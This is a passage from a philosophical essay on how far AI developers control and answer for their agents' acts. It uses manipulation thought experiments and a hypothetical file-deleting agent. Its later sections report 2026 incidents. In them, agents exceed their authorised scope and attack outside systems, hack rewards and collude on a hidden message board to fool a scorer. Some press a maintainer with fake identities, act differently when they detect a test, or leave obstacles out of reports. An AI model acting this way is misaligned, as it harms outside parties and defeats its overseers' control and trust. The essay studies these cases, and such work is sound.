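The goddess Diana and an invented mother are two other makers useful for comparison. Tierney and Glick's *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood* discusses a version of Mele's zygote story in which Manny, at thirty, finds a wallet and keeps the $500 in it because Diana assembled his zygote to make sure that he would. The mother teaches her son to return lost property. The figures for the mother are also invented, and those for Diana assume that Diana would otherwise have made an honest man.

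| Influence | Act | Chance without it | Chance with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diana's design | Manny keeps the money | 0% | 100% | +100 points |
| The mother's teaching | Her son returns a wallet | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| The developer's training | The agent asks first | 95% | 99.9% | +4.9 points |
| The developer's training | The agent deletes without asking | 5% | 0.1% | −4.9 points |

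A figure for how much someone raised a probability means little unless the alternative is specified. The table shows the mother having more influence than the developer because it compares the finished agent with an early version that already asked 95% of the time. If a model with no such training would have asked in 10% of cases, the developer raised the chance by 89.9 points relative to that model.

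Probability raising is also a poor guide to who controlled an act, because the last step before an act usually raises its probability at least as much as any earlier step. Manny's decision to keep the money raised the probability of the theft from almost 0 to almost 1, and so did Diana's decision thirty years earlier.

### The most stable cause

Deery and Nahmias proposed in 2017 to break such ties by asking which earlier factor an act depends on most stably. Their theory of causation develops a common idea, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* puts roughly as follows: if one thing causes another, then changing the first in the right way should change the second. Most acts have many causes in this sense. Deery and Nahmias call the one with the strongest connection to the act its causal source. They judge strength in two ways, which Tierney and Glick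 call reliability and stability:

- **Reliability:** in the circumstances as they are, the connection correctly predicts what happens to the act under a wide range of changes to the cause.
- **Stability:** the connection still holds when many of the circumstances are different.

Suppose that Danny, an ordinary man who is also in a deterministic universe, lives exactly the life that Manny lives and also keeps the money. Once Danny has decided to keep it, he will do so whatever the weather or the color of the wallet, though he might stop if a police officer suddenly appeared. Hardly anything in the distant past predicts the theft across as many circumstances as his decision does, so Danny is its causal source. Manny's decision has an equally stable connection to his theft, but Diana's decision has a more stable one, because she would have planned for the police officer too. Deery and Nahmias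 conclude that she is the source of Manny's theft, and that Danny can be free and responsible in a way that Manny can't.

Marius Usher objects that Diana finished her work thirty years earlier, so she can't do anything about it if it rains on the day. Tierney and Glick reply that the test concerns what she would have done in a world where it was going to rain. In that world, she would have known about the rain in advance and adjusted her plan.

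Real makers lack this foresight. Deery and Nahmias have since argued that perfect prediction is impossible in any world with laws like ours. If they are right, nobody could have as stable a connection to another agent's acts as Diana has. A developer doesn't know which folders its agent will encounter, so it can't adjust the training to each one. It has to produce a disposition that still works in folders nobody thought of.

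The mother isn't the source of her son's honesty with the wallet. The effect of her teaching depends on his friends, on how short of money he is, and on whether he was listening. His decision to return the wallet, by contrast, gets it back to its owner in nearly all these circumstances. Gudmunsen allows that if parents or a cult indoctrinate a child from birth, they may well be the causal source of many things the child later does.

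The developer's connection to the agent's asking is much more stable than the mother's connection to her son's honesty, since the agent asks in response to 99.9% of ambiguous requests from all kinds of users. Whether the developer or something inside the agent is the source of the asking depends partly on what the developer does after release. If the developer monitors the agent and retrains it whenever it starts asking less often, the developer restores the result much as Diana would, and the connection becomes even more stable.

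Nobody has a connection like that to the bookkeeper's loss. If every request carries the same small risk, the agent's training made it likely to ask her, and the deletion depended on a random draw. If the agent instead fails on a certain kind of odd folder, it deletes such folders for almost any user at any time, and the folder is a better candidate for the causal source than anything the developer did.

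### Potholes and hired killers

A developer shouldn't rely on that result to avoid responsibility. Tierney and Glick describe a driver who isn't paying attention, hits a pothole and crashes. The distraction and the pothole were both necessary for the crash, but the pothole may predict a crash in more circumstances than the distraction does. On Deery and Nahmias's account, the pothole would then be the causal source and the driver wouldn't be responsible, but he plainly is. Likewise, a developer that skipped its tests can't excuse itself by blaming the odd folder.

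Tierney and Glick also show that reliability and stability can conflict. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill his enemy, and she poisons the enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening. The assassin's decision is more reliably connected to the murder, because the enemy would still have died if she had chosen another day or method. The boss's decision is more stably connected to it, because the assassin would go ahead even if she caught a cold, and he could hire someone else if she failed.

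If a causal source has to win on both counts, neither of them is the source of the murder, so neither is responsible. If winning on one count is enough, both are responsible, which sounds right. But Manny's decision is as reliable as Diana's, so he also becomes a source of his theft, and the difference between him and Danny disappears. It also disappears if sourcehood comes in degrees, because Manny's decision is connected to his theft exactly as strongly as Danny's is to his.

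This is a serious problem for Deery and Nahmias, who need Diana to take away Manny's responsibility while Danny keeps his. It matters less for comparing how much control different makers have, because that comparison requires only degrees of control. The developer is somewhat like the boss, since it determines that the agent will ask, and the agent is somewhat like the assassin, since the question's wording and the files it mentions depend on how the agent handles the request. Tierney and Glick themselves think causal sources can tell us how best to prevent something, but not who is to blame for it.

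According to Tierney and Glick, if Diana couldn't ensure the theft, and her decision no longer had the strongest connection to it, Deery and Nahmias would say that Manny is in a position to be responsible after all. This verdict is right for the mother's son but doubtful in other cases. Suppose the psychologists who gave Sally a killer's values used a procedure that works on only 5% of people, and it happened to work on her. She seems no more responsible than if it had worked on everyone. The success rate measures the psychologists' chance of changing her. It doesn't measure how strongly the new values influence her once she has them. A developer's training run could likewise have a low chance of producing a disposition that is very firm once produced.

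### Controlling a total without controlling its parts

The developer controls the yearly number of deletions much more closely than it controls any one of them. In the file case, the standard deviation is about 45, only about 2% of the expected 2,000 deletions. For rare, independent events, this ratio is roughly $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $n$ is the number of requests and $p$ is the rate per request, so the total becomes proportionally more predictable as use grows.

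| Requests a year | Expected deletions | Standard deviation | As a share of the expected total | Chance of deletion on the next request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 45 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 200,000,000 | 200,000 | 447 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last column stays the same because increasing the agent's number of users does not help the developer predict whether the next user will lose her files.

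The same is true of the choice between releasing at 0.1% and at 0.02%. Even a very bad year at the lower rate would be far better than a very good year at the higher one. But if both versions of the agent drew the same random number for each request, only about 8 requests in 10,000 would turn out differently, and the developer's choice doesn't single out the bookkeeper's request as one of them.

A person can be under the same sort of control. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, discusses Mele's example of Carl, who has committed himself to eating no snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him an urge to eat one. Carl can always resist, and he gives in about 5% of the time, so he eats about nine snacks over 182 days. If the days are independent, the chance that he never gives in is $0.95^{182}$, which is less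 than 1 in 10,000. The manipulator can be almost sure of breaking Carl's commitment without determining what Carl does on any particular day. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack should depend on whether the urge came from a manipulator or arose normally. So Carl can be responsible for each snack while the manipulator is responsible for the total of about nine.

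### Copies that fail together

The developer has less control over the total number of deletions if the deletions aren't independent, and copies of one model are likely to fail together. Human assistants have different upbringings, so a peculiarity in one is unlikely to appear in all the others. Every copy of the file agent has the same weights, so if one copy misreads a certain kind of folder, the others will tend to misread it too. A deployer may also give every copy the same badly worded instructions.

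Even a tiny correlation matters when there are millions of requests. If any two requests have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

With $\rho = 0$, this gives a standard deviation of 45. With $\rho = 0.001$, which is too small to notice by comparing a few hundred requests, the standard deviation rises to about 2,000, as large as the expected total.

Suppose the agent deletes files only when it encounters folders in a certain format. There is a 50% chance that a software company will adopt this format next year. If it does, the format will appear in 0.2% of requests, and otherwise it won't appear at all. As of January, each request still has a 0.1% chance of ending in a deletion, but the yearly total will be either zero or about 4,000, and the developer can't tell which. The correlation between the outcomes of any two requests is almost exactly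 0.001.

Shared weights therefore weaken the developer's control over the total while the developer doesn't know about the flaw. Once the developer finds it, shared weights help, because one correction fixes every copy, whereas an employer with a thousand careless assistants has to retrain them one by one.

### Sources that aren't agents

Gudmunsen adopts Deery and Nahmias's idea of a causal source. Partly because of the pothole case, however, he thinks a causal source can take away someone's autonomy only if it is an agent. Under his condition, which he calls Agentless Sources, a person isn't autonomous in doing something, and can't be responsible for it, if another agent's action is its causal source.

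The condition would be untenable if it made ordinary people unfree, since we influence one another all the time. Gudmunsen answers that other people are the causal source of only some of what we do, such as certain habits and tastes. An agent lacks responsibility in general only if other agents are the source of a large enough share of what it does.

He also thinks evolution protects us from being controlled by others. Nobody chooses to want sugar and salt or to react to danger, but no agent gave us these dispositions either. To take over a person's conduct, someone would have to influence it more than that person's reasoning and evolved motives combined. Most artificial agents have no such protection, because nothing competes with the designer's influence.

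This suggests that a designer could make an autonomous agent by leaving its dispositions to chance, as Diana would if she fixed one of Ernie's acts and picked the rest of his character at random. A designer could also let agents evolve.

A developer who leaves an agent's values to chance gives up less control than it seems. Suppose a developer writes ten sets of values, each of which would make the agent obedient, and picks one at random. Chance determines which set the agent gets, but the developer is still the source of its obedience, because any of the sets would have produced it.

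Evolving artificial agents raises a similar problem. Gudmunsen says that people designed dogs by selective breeding, though he thinks dogs may be a borderline case. Mutations are as random in a kennel as in the wild, but breeders choose which dogs have puppies. A developer that decides which artificial agents survive is likewise breeding them. To meet Gudmunsen's condition, it would have to give up most of its control over which agents survive, and so over what it ends up with.

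### Where training by rewards falls

Reinforcement learning is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Random sampling produces varied attempts, and training strengthens some of them according to a scoring rule the developer chose. But the rule doesn't fully determine the result, and an engineer could repeat the training to find out how much it does determine.

Suppose a developer trains 50 agents with different random seeds and a scoring rule that rewards asking before deleting, and 50 more with a rule that rewards only speed. All the agents in the first group ask, and none in the second do. The scoring rule is then a much more stable cause of asking than the seeds are. Suppose also that 20 agents in each group put the user's files in date order, which neither rule rewarded. The developer's choice of rule made no difference to that habit, so it isn't the habit's source.

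By Gudmunsen's condition, such an agent could be autonomous in sorting files but not in asking permission. If its deletions came from a quirk of the random seed, it could be autonomous in those too. This result is strange, since the agent may have no reason for sorting or deleting. Gudmunsen can reply that his condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that a moral agent must also respond to moral reasons. A habit that comes from a random seed can meet his condition, because no other agent produced it, without being a choice.

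### Whether the maker has to intend the act

Waller, who thinks Ernie deserves less blame because Diana effectively intended his act, would judge the deletions by what the developer wanted. Gudmunsen rejects Waller's appeal to intention with another story about Diana. To make Ernie, Diana has to implant the zygote in Mary, and she foresees that this will change Mary's values and lead Mary to do something else twenty years later. Gudmunsen thinks Diana has still manipulated Mary, even though Diana doesn't care whether Mary does it.

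The story is convincing, and it fits the developer, which expects deletions without wanting any. But Diana foresees the particular thing Mary will do, while the developer foresees only the number of deletions. Someone could therefore agree with Gudmunsen about Mary and still deny that the developer has manipulated its agent into deleting the bookkeeper's accounts.

Deery and Nahmias cite studies in which people were more inclined to see a manipulator as the cause of someone else's act, and as responsible for it, if she had intended the act than if she had brought it about unintentionally.

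A simple explanation may be that people who want a result usually do something when it fails to appear. A developer that wants its agent to ask first will test for asking, retrain the agent when it doesn't ask, and test again. This makes the connection between the developer and the asking more stable. Nobody would have stepped in if the bookkeeper's accounts had survived. On this explanation, the maker's intention matters to the agent's freedom because it usually strengthens the maker's control.

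### Manipulators and radio signals

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr 2024) divides the philosophers who excuse agents like Sally into two camps. The manipulator-focused camp, which includes Waller and Gudmunsen, holds that being subject to another agent's will reduces Sally's freedom and responsibility. The bypassing camp holds that her new values got past her ability to assess and revise them.

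Cases involving natural forces, such as the storm that changed Natalie, are a good test because they have no manipulator. In a similar case from Xiaofei Liu, Plum grows up exposed to radio signals that shape his character and thinking. The signals are sent at random by a machine that nobody designed or controls. Under their influence, Plum kills White. Liu thinks Plum is responsible, because he doesn't differ in any relevant way from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.

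De Marco replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals do. They might suddenly replace the values of a man who could never have wanted to kill White, leaving only the new values to restrain him. Or they might only prompt him, as a friend's provoking remark would. A bypassing theorist can excuse Plum in the first case and hold him responsible in the second, and can reach the same verdicts if a person sends the signals.

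This seems right, and it counts against Gudmunsen's condition. He says that a lightning strike might be a powerful causal source of what someone does, but that such random sources don't undermine autonomy. If lightning turned a gentle man into a killer overnight, most people would want to excuse him, and learning that nobody had aimed it wouldn't change their minds.

There are many cases between a prompt and a complete change of values, and De Marco suggests that responsibility may shrink gradually as the change gets more severe. He finds it harder to judge a case in which someone nudges Plum slightly throughout his life until he kills White. Each nudge is weak, Plum keeps control of what he does, and advertisers treat the rest of us in much the same way. But De Marco adds that it might matter if the nudges came so quickly that they soon added up to something larger, or if Plum had no chance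 to shed the new attitudes or learn to resist them.

Reinforcement learning has both of these features. It makes many small updates in quick succession, and each one changes the weights directly without giving the model a chance to assess it. But as on Fischer's view, this could excuse a model only if it was already an agent with its own values when training began.

### How weak a design would have to be

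If a maker's control comes in degrees, there may be a level below which it no longer takes away the agent's freedom. Courtenage concedes that a machine with a loose enough design might be responsible for what it does. He doesn't say where the threshold lies or how to measure it, but he compares it to one the philosopher Michael Garnett proposed for people. Garnett argues that people can act freely and be responsible even when others cause what they do. Nobody entirely escapes the influence of teachers and other people, but that influence can be weak enough to leave us the freedom a decent life requires, including responsibility for ourselves.

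A percentage would be a poor way to set such a threshold. List's friends can predict with near certainty that he won't order alcohol, but this doesn't make him any less free, so an agent that asks first 99.9% of the time could also be free. It would be more useful to know what the agent does when it has a good reason to act differently.

Suppose two file agents both ask the user about 99.9% of ambiguous requests. An engineer then gives each agent 1,000 new requests in which the user says that she can't answer questions for six hours, that the full disk will stop the payroll within an hour, and that every file has a backup. One agent still asks and waits in 995 cases. The other clears enough space to keep the payroll running in 950. Training may have raised the chance of asking by the same amount in both, but the second agent's behavior depends much more on the situation. If either agent has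 the sort of freedom that a loose design could leave, it is the second.

A hard-line philosopher could accept this test as it stands. Courtenage might not, because the developer could have trained the second agent to make these exceptions. Its good judgment would then also be part of the design. The engineer could partly answer him by using reasons the developer never considered, but Courtenage could still say that the agent weighs those reasons by standards that came from its training.

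The comparison with people also has limits. Parents, teachers, friends and employers influence most of us in different ways, and we can argue with them and sometimes change their minds. The file agent learned from the writing of millions of strangers during pretraining, which might count as a similarly varied influence, but a single developer then chose which of the resulting tendencies to strengthen. If the agent disagreed with that choice, the developer could train the disagreement away.

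## What developers can in fact foresee and steer

The file agent's developer is unusually well informed. It has measured the rate of unauthorised deletions, knows that training lowered the rate, and knows roughly what it would take to lower it further. Much of the argument about responsibility depends on whether real developers know as much. Matthias thinks the makers of learning machines can't predict how those machines will behave, while those who hold developers responsible for patterns of behaviour assume that developers can at least predict the pattern. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that developers can often measure and correct a tendency once they think to look for it, but are much worse at predicting which tendencies their training will produce.

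### Side effects of training

Emergent misalignment is the best-known example of a tendency that nobody predicted. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, summarises their experiments. They fine-tuned several language models on examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming. It did not appear when the researchers used secure code or presented the insecure code as teaching material.

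The harmful and harmless training sets both contained insecure code, but the harmless one presented it as teaching material. An engineer who inspected only the code could not have told them apart. Perhaps the models learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a user insecure code without saying so.

These experiments show that developers can have control over an outcome without foreseeing it. Training a model on the insecure code makes toxic answers more likely, and a developer could prevent them by choosing other data. But the first people to train a model on that code had no reason to expect toxic answers. Developers who do it now have a reason to test for them, so a training run that could have been an innocent mistake in 2024 could be negligent in 2026.

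Ordinary training data can have side effects too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, models went along with harmful requests more readily after fine-tuning on harmless data, and further rounds of fine-tuning either strengthened this tendency or left it unchanged. A deployer that adapts a released model to its own business could therefore undo some of the developer's work without meaning to.

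Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the trainer didn't intend, such as passing a programming test by tampering with it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated the effects of reward hacking in September 2026, as part of an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems. It built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. None of Anthropic's eight production models attacked in the simulation, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to hack its rewards attacked in 38% of runs.

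This is good evidence that rewarding one kind of cheating can produce much more serious misconduct, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, where developers try to remove such rewards. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models push past boundaries more than others, but hasn't confirmed it.

Anthropic also searched its training records for the source of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2% to 3% of training episodes for Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the worst incident, and did not become more common during training. Anthropic found no single root cause. So a developer with nearly complete records may still be unable to explain why its model has a certain tendency. That doesn't excuse the developer for releasing the model, because a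 developer can know that a tendency exists without knowing its cause.

### Training the same model twice

If developers train one model with a change and one without it, any difference between the two may come from the random seed rather than the change. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model with 35 billion weights three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The spread among the three runs was wider than the effect of any change to the data or method that the paper tested. The largest of those effects was 6.3 percentage points, and the paper estimates that confirming it would take about 11 runs of each version. Confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Few developers could afford this for a large model, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because of their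 cost.

Some traits hardly changed, however. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words long. A developer can therefore have firm control over one of a model's traits and little over another.

The seed can also affect who gets hurt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that models trained in the same way fail on different jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. If file agents vary like this, a second training run might have produced an agent with the same 0.1% deletion rate that deleted somebody else's accounts instead of the bookkeeper's. The paper also cites evidence from image classifiers and small or fine-tuned language models that training runs can diverge even when every seed is fixed, because of tiny differences in hardware arithmetic. Recording the seeds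 may therefore not be enough to reproduce a training run.

Anthropic had to decide under this kind of uncertainty when it trained Mythos 5. It trained one version of the model with exercises that set impossible tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these exercises, but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. In Anthropic's tests, the second version behaved slightly worse, but the gap was within the variation it had seen between past runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

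During a cybersecurity exercise, a configuration error connected Mythos 5 to the real internet, although its instructions said it had no access. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later resumed the model's training from a midway point with a wider set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake based on imperfect information.

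Variation between runs is only a partial excuse. It is a good reason to doubt that the missing exercises caused the gap. But Anthropic was also choosing between two finished models, and that choice didn't depend on whether the exercises or the seed had made one of them worse. More testing of both could have shown which was worse, at least on the behaviours tested. The better excuse is that Anthropic hadn't been tracking biased reasoning closely, so more of the same tests might have missed the problem. Whether Anthropic was at fault for not tracking it closely depends on how obvious the need to test for it was before the incident.

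### What a measured rate covers

Once a model is finished, a developer can run it many times and count the failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did this unintentionally in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, which it breaks down as follows.

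| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the person in charge to approve it. He refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

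If the runs were independent, 9 out of 43 would imply an underlying rate of about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5, and 1 out of 35 would imply about 0.5% to 15% for Sol. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs weren't fully independent: one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

The rates were also measured under unusual conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, badly worded instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol, says that the instructions named several systems as out of bounds but did not explicitly tell the agents how they could use the internet. AISI admits that it had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment. The developers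 had shaped the models' tendencies, but AISI shares the responsibility because it controlled many of the conditions that turned those tendencies into actions.

In September, AISI tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with no connection to live systems, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on out-of-bounds software in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Yet OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Its own evidence includes a simulation of everyday programming work, for which Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for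 Sol.

Astra did more than four times worse than Sol in one test and about twice as well in the other. Both results can be right, because a disposition is tied to a kind of situation, and the two tests used very different situations. A developer that knew only the everyday-work result could honestly say that its new model was safer and still be badly wrong about how the model would behave in a hacking exercise. A single figure for how often a model misbehaves doesn't satisfy the epistemic condition for every use of the model.

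A model may also behave differently if it notices that it is in a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of its September results. Anthropic ran 150 simulations based partly on its own incidents, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of them, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. Even a model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real can do real damage, because it can be wrong about what is real. During its incident, Mythos 5 called the real internet a simulation.

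Rare failures are hard to find even with a perfect test. If a model fails in none of $n$ independent runs, the developer can be about 95% confident only that its failure rate is below $3/n$. The file agent's developer would need about 3,000 ambiguous requests without a single deletion to rule out a rate of 0.1%. To rule out a rate of one in a million, which would still mean two deletions a year, the developer would need 3 million such requests, more than its users make in a year. A developer can foresee common failures from a modest number of tests, but it may learn about the rarest ones only from its users.

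### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a set of tests in which tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, had to exploit flaws in software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. Many of those that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

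How foreseeable this was depends on how specifically one describes it. OpenAI had good reason to expect some cheating. METR had already published its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* on such agents in May. According to URIBurner's summary of the report, agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The summary is second-hand, but other figures make it believable. The Decoder reports that when AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks with clear rules, all five tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

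The agents' cooperation was harder to foresee. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, which suggests that someone had considered what might happen otherwise, although the aim may only have been to keep the test results clean. METR mentions precursor activity from 26 June onwards, and earlier incidents during training that were outside the scope of its investigation, so it is unclear how much warning OpenAI had. There is less reason to think that anyone expected hundreds of agents to attack another company.

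The case of John, who knocked Mary off the treadmill, raised the same question about how specific foresight must be. Someone who thinks a person must foresee this particular kind of event will probably excuse OpenAI for the attack. Someone who requires only the belief that somebody might get hurt has a stronger case against OpenAI, but must also show that it knew, or should have known, that its agents could reach other people's systems, because an agent that cheats on a test usually hurts nobody outside the test. Either way, the excuse is much weaker for tests that developers have run since July.

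The Decoder also reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether it emerged suddenly. The answers would help to assign blame as well as to prevent further incidents. A tendency that grew over many runs probably left signs that someone should have noticed, whereas one that appeared suddenly may have left none.

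Testing agents separately would not have been enough. Suppose, using invented figures, that one agent in 10,000 would set up a message board if it could, and that many others would join one if they found it. A test of 1,000 isolated agents would have about a 90% chance of including no such founder. A launch of 30,000 agents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one, and the others could then join. The developer could therefore measure a lone agent's behavior very accurately and still not foresee what the whole group would do.

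### Correcting a known fault

Developers are better at correcting faults they have already identified. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents could do this work. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and privacy violations, and gave each to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents proposed training methods and tested them on small open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

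For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

Training raised the rate at which the file agent avoids unauthorised deletions from 95% to 99.9%, which closes 98% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined several tests of the same fault using the geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. Combining the tests matters because agents that worked on only one test found methods that didn't carry over to others.

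The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. But the comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. An earlier system, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), also reduced several kinds of safety failure with little human help.

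In a further experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 to avoid all ten faults at once. After about 60 hours, the model reached an alignment score of 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released after full training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

This strengthens the case that developers have control over the faults they know about. A developer that has measured a fault and could reduce it in a few days can't plausibly claim that the model's behaviour is beyond its control. But the corrections had side effects. In the main experiments, the small models became worse at following precise instructions after the training for each of the ten faults, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Each drop passed the researchers' check because it was within the margin of error, but ten drops out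 of ten are unlikely to be chance. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The agents could work only on faults that somebody had found a way to measure. Chen and colleagues accept that unknown or rare faults remain a problem, because without a test there is nothing to improve. The control condition depends on the epistemic one here, because a developer may be able to correct almost any tendency it can measure but have no practical way to correct one it hasn't noticed.

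People who use a finished model can also steer it with instructions, but not always equally well. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. Anthropic replayed the episode from key points with different information. The model acted against the company in about 69% of the unmodified replays, in 23% with an added notice that access was not permitted, and in none with a direct message prohibiting it. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

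A deployer can take on much of the responsibility for a model that reliably follows a clear prohibition, provided the developer explains that the model needs one. If the model sometimes ignores a prohibition that the deployer has given properly, the developer is responsible for the failure.

### Holding a model back

A developer that can't correct a model in time can decide not to release it. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the model wasn't good enough at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done. To make this decision, OpenAI had to find these tendencies in its tests and take them seriously, but it didn't need to know what had caused them or which users would suffer from them.

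OpenAI's decision to hold back a finished product counts against any general claim that developers have no control over what their models will do to users. Competitors will also find it harder to argue that nobody could be expected to do the same. But the decision depended on OpenAI's own tests and its own judgment of what was good enough.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its other results harder to trust. Nearly two months of further work therefore did not produce a clear improvement over the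 older model, though the comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 is better than the model OpenAI withheld.

A tendency can also become more dangerous without becoming more common if the model gains capabilities. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into its hardest simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A developer that accepts a rate of unauthorised action because each instance does little harm has to reconsider when the model can do more harm.

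Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them. This limits the damage the models can do without changing what they tend to do, much as a folder of restorable files would have limited the damage from the file agent. A developer can set such limits without foreseeing each way a model might misbehave. It does need to know which systems the model can reach, but it can check this on its own equipment before it starts.

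## Whether agency in the system would lighten the developer's responsibility

Suppose a later version of the file agent has everything Keshet, Véliz and other critics think present systems lack. It understands what it promises, it cares whether it hurts people, and others can fairly blame it. It loses patience with a bookkeeper who is slow to answer its questions and deletes her accounts without permission. The agent is to blame for her loss. Is the developer any less to blame than when the agent was only a program?

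Matthias and Sparrow both treat a machine's growing independence as taking responsibility away from the people around it. This could happen if there were a fixed amount of responsibility for each harm and some of it fell to the machine, or if the machine's free choice broke the connection between the developer's work and the harm.

### Whether responsibility comes in a fixed amount

English criminal law doesn't divide a fixed amount of guilt among offenders. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, quotes an 1861 act under which anyone who aids or procures a serious crime can be punished "as a principal offender". A court can convict a getaway driver without reducing the robber's conviction to a lesser offence.

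Moral blame seems to work the same way. Alex Kaiserman elsewhere calls the opposite assumption the pie fallacy, because it treats responsibility as a pie from which each extra person takes a slice. He follows Michael Zimmerman, on whom Kiener also relied, in holding that how responsible someone is depends only on that person, the outcome and the relations between them. The table compares three cases in which A shoots V and V dies.

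| Case | Part that A's shot played in the death | Chockler and Halpern's figure for A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A shoots | Caused it | 1 |
| A and B shoot at once, and either bullet would have killed V | Caused it, as B's shot also did | 1/2 |
| A and B shoot at once, and V is so tough that it takes both bullets | Contributed to it | 1 |

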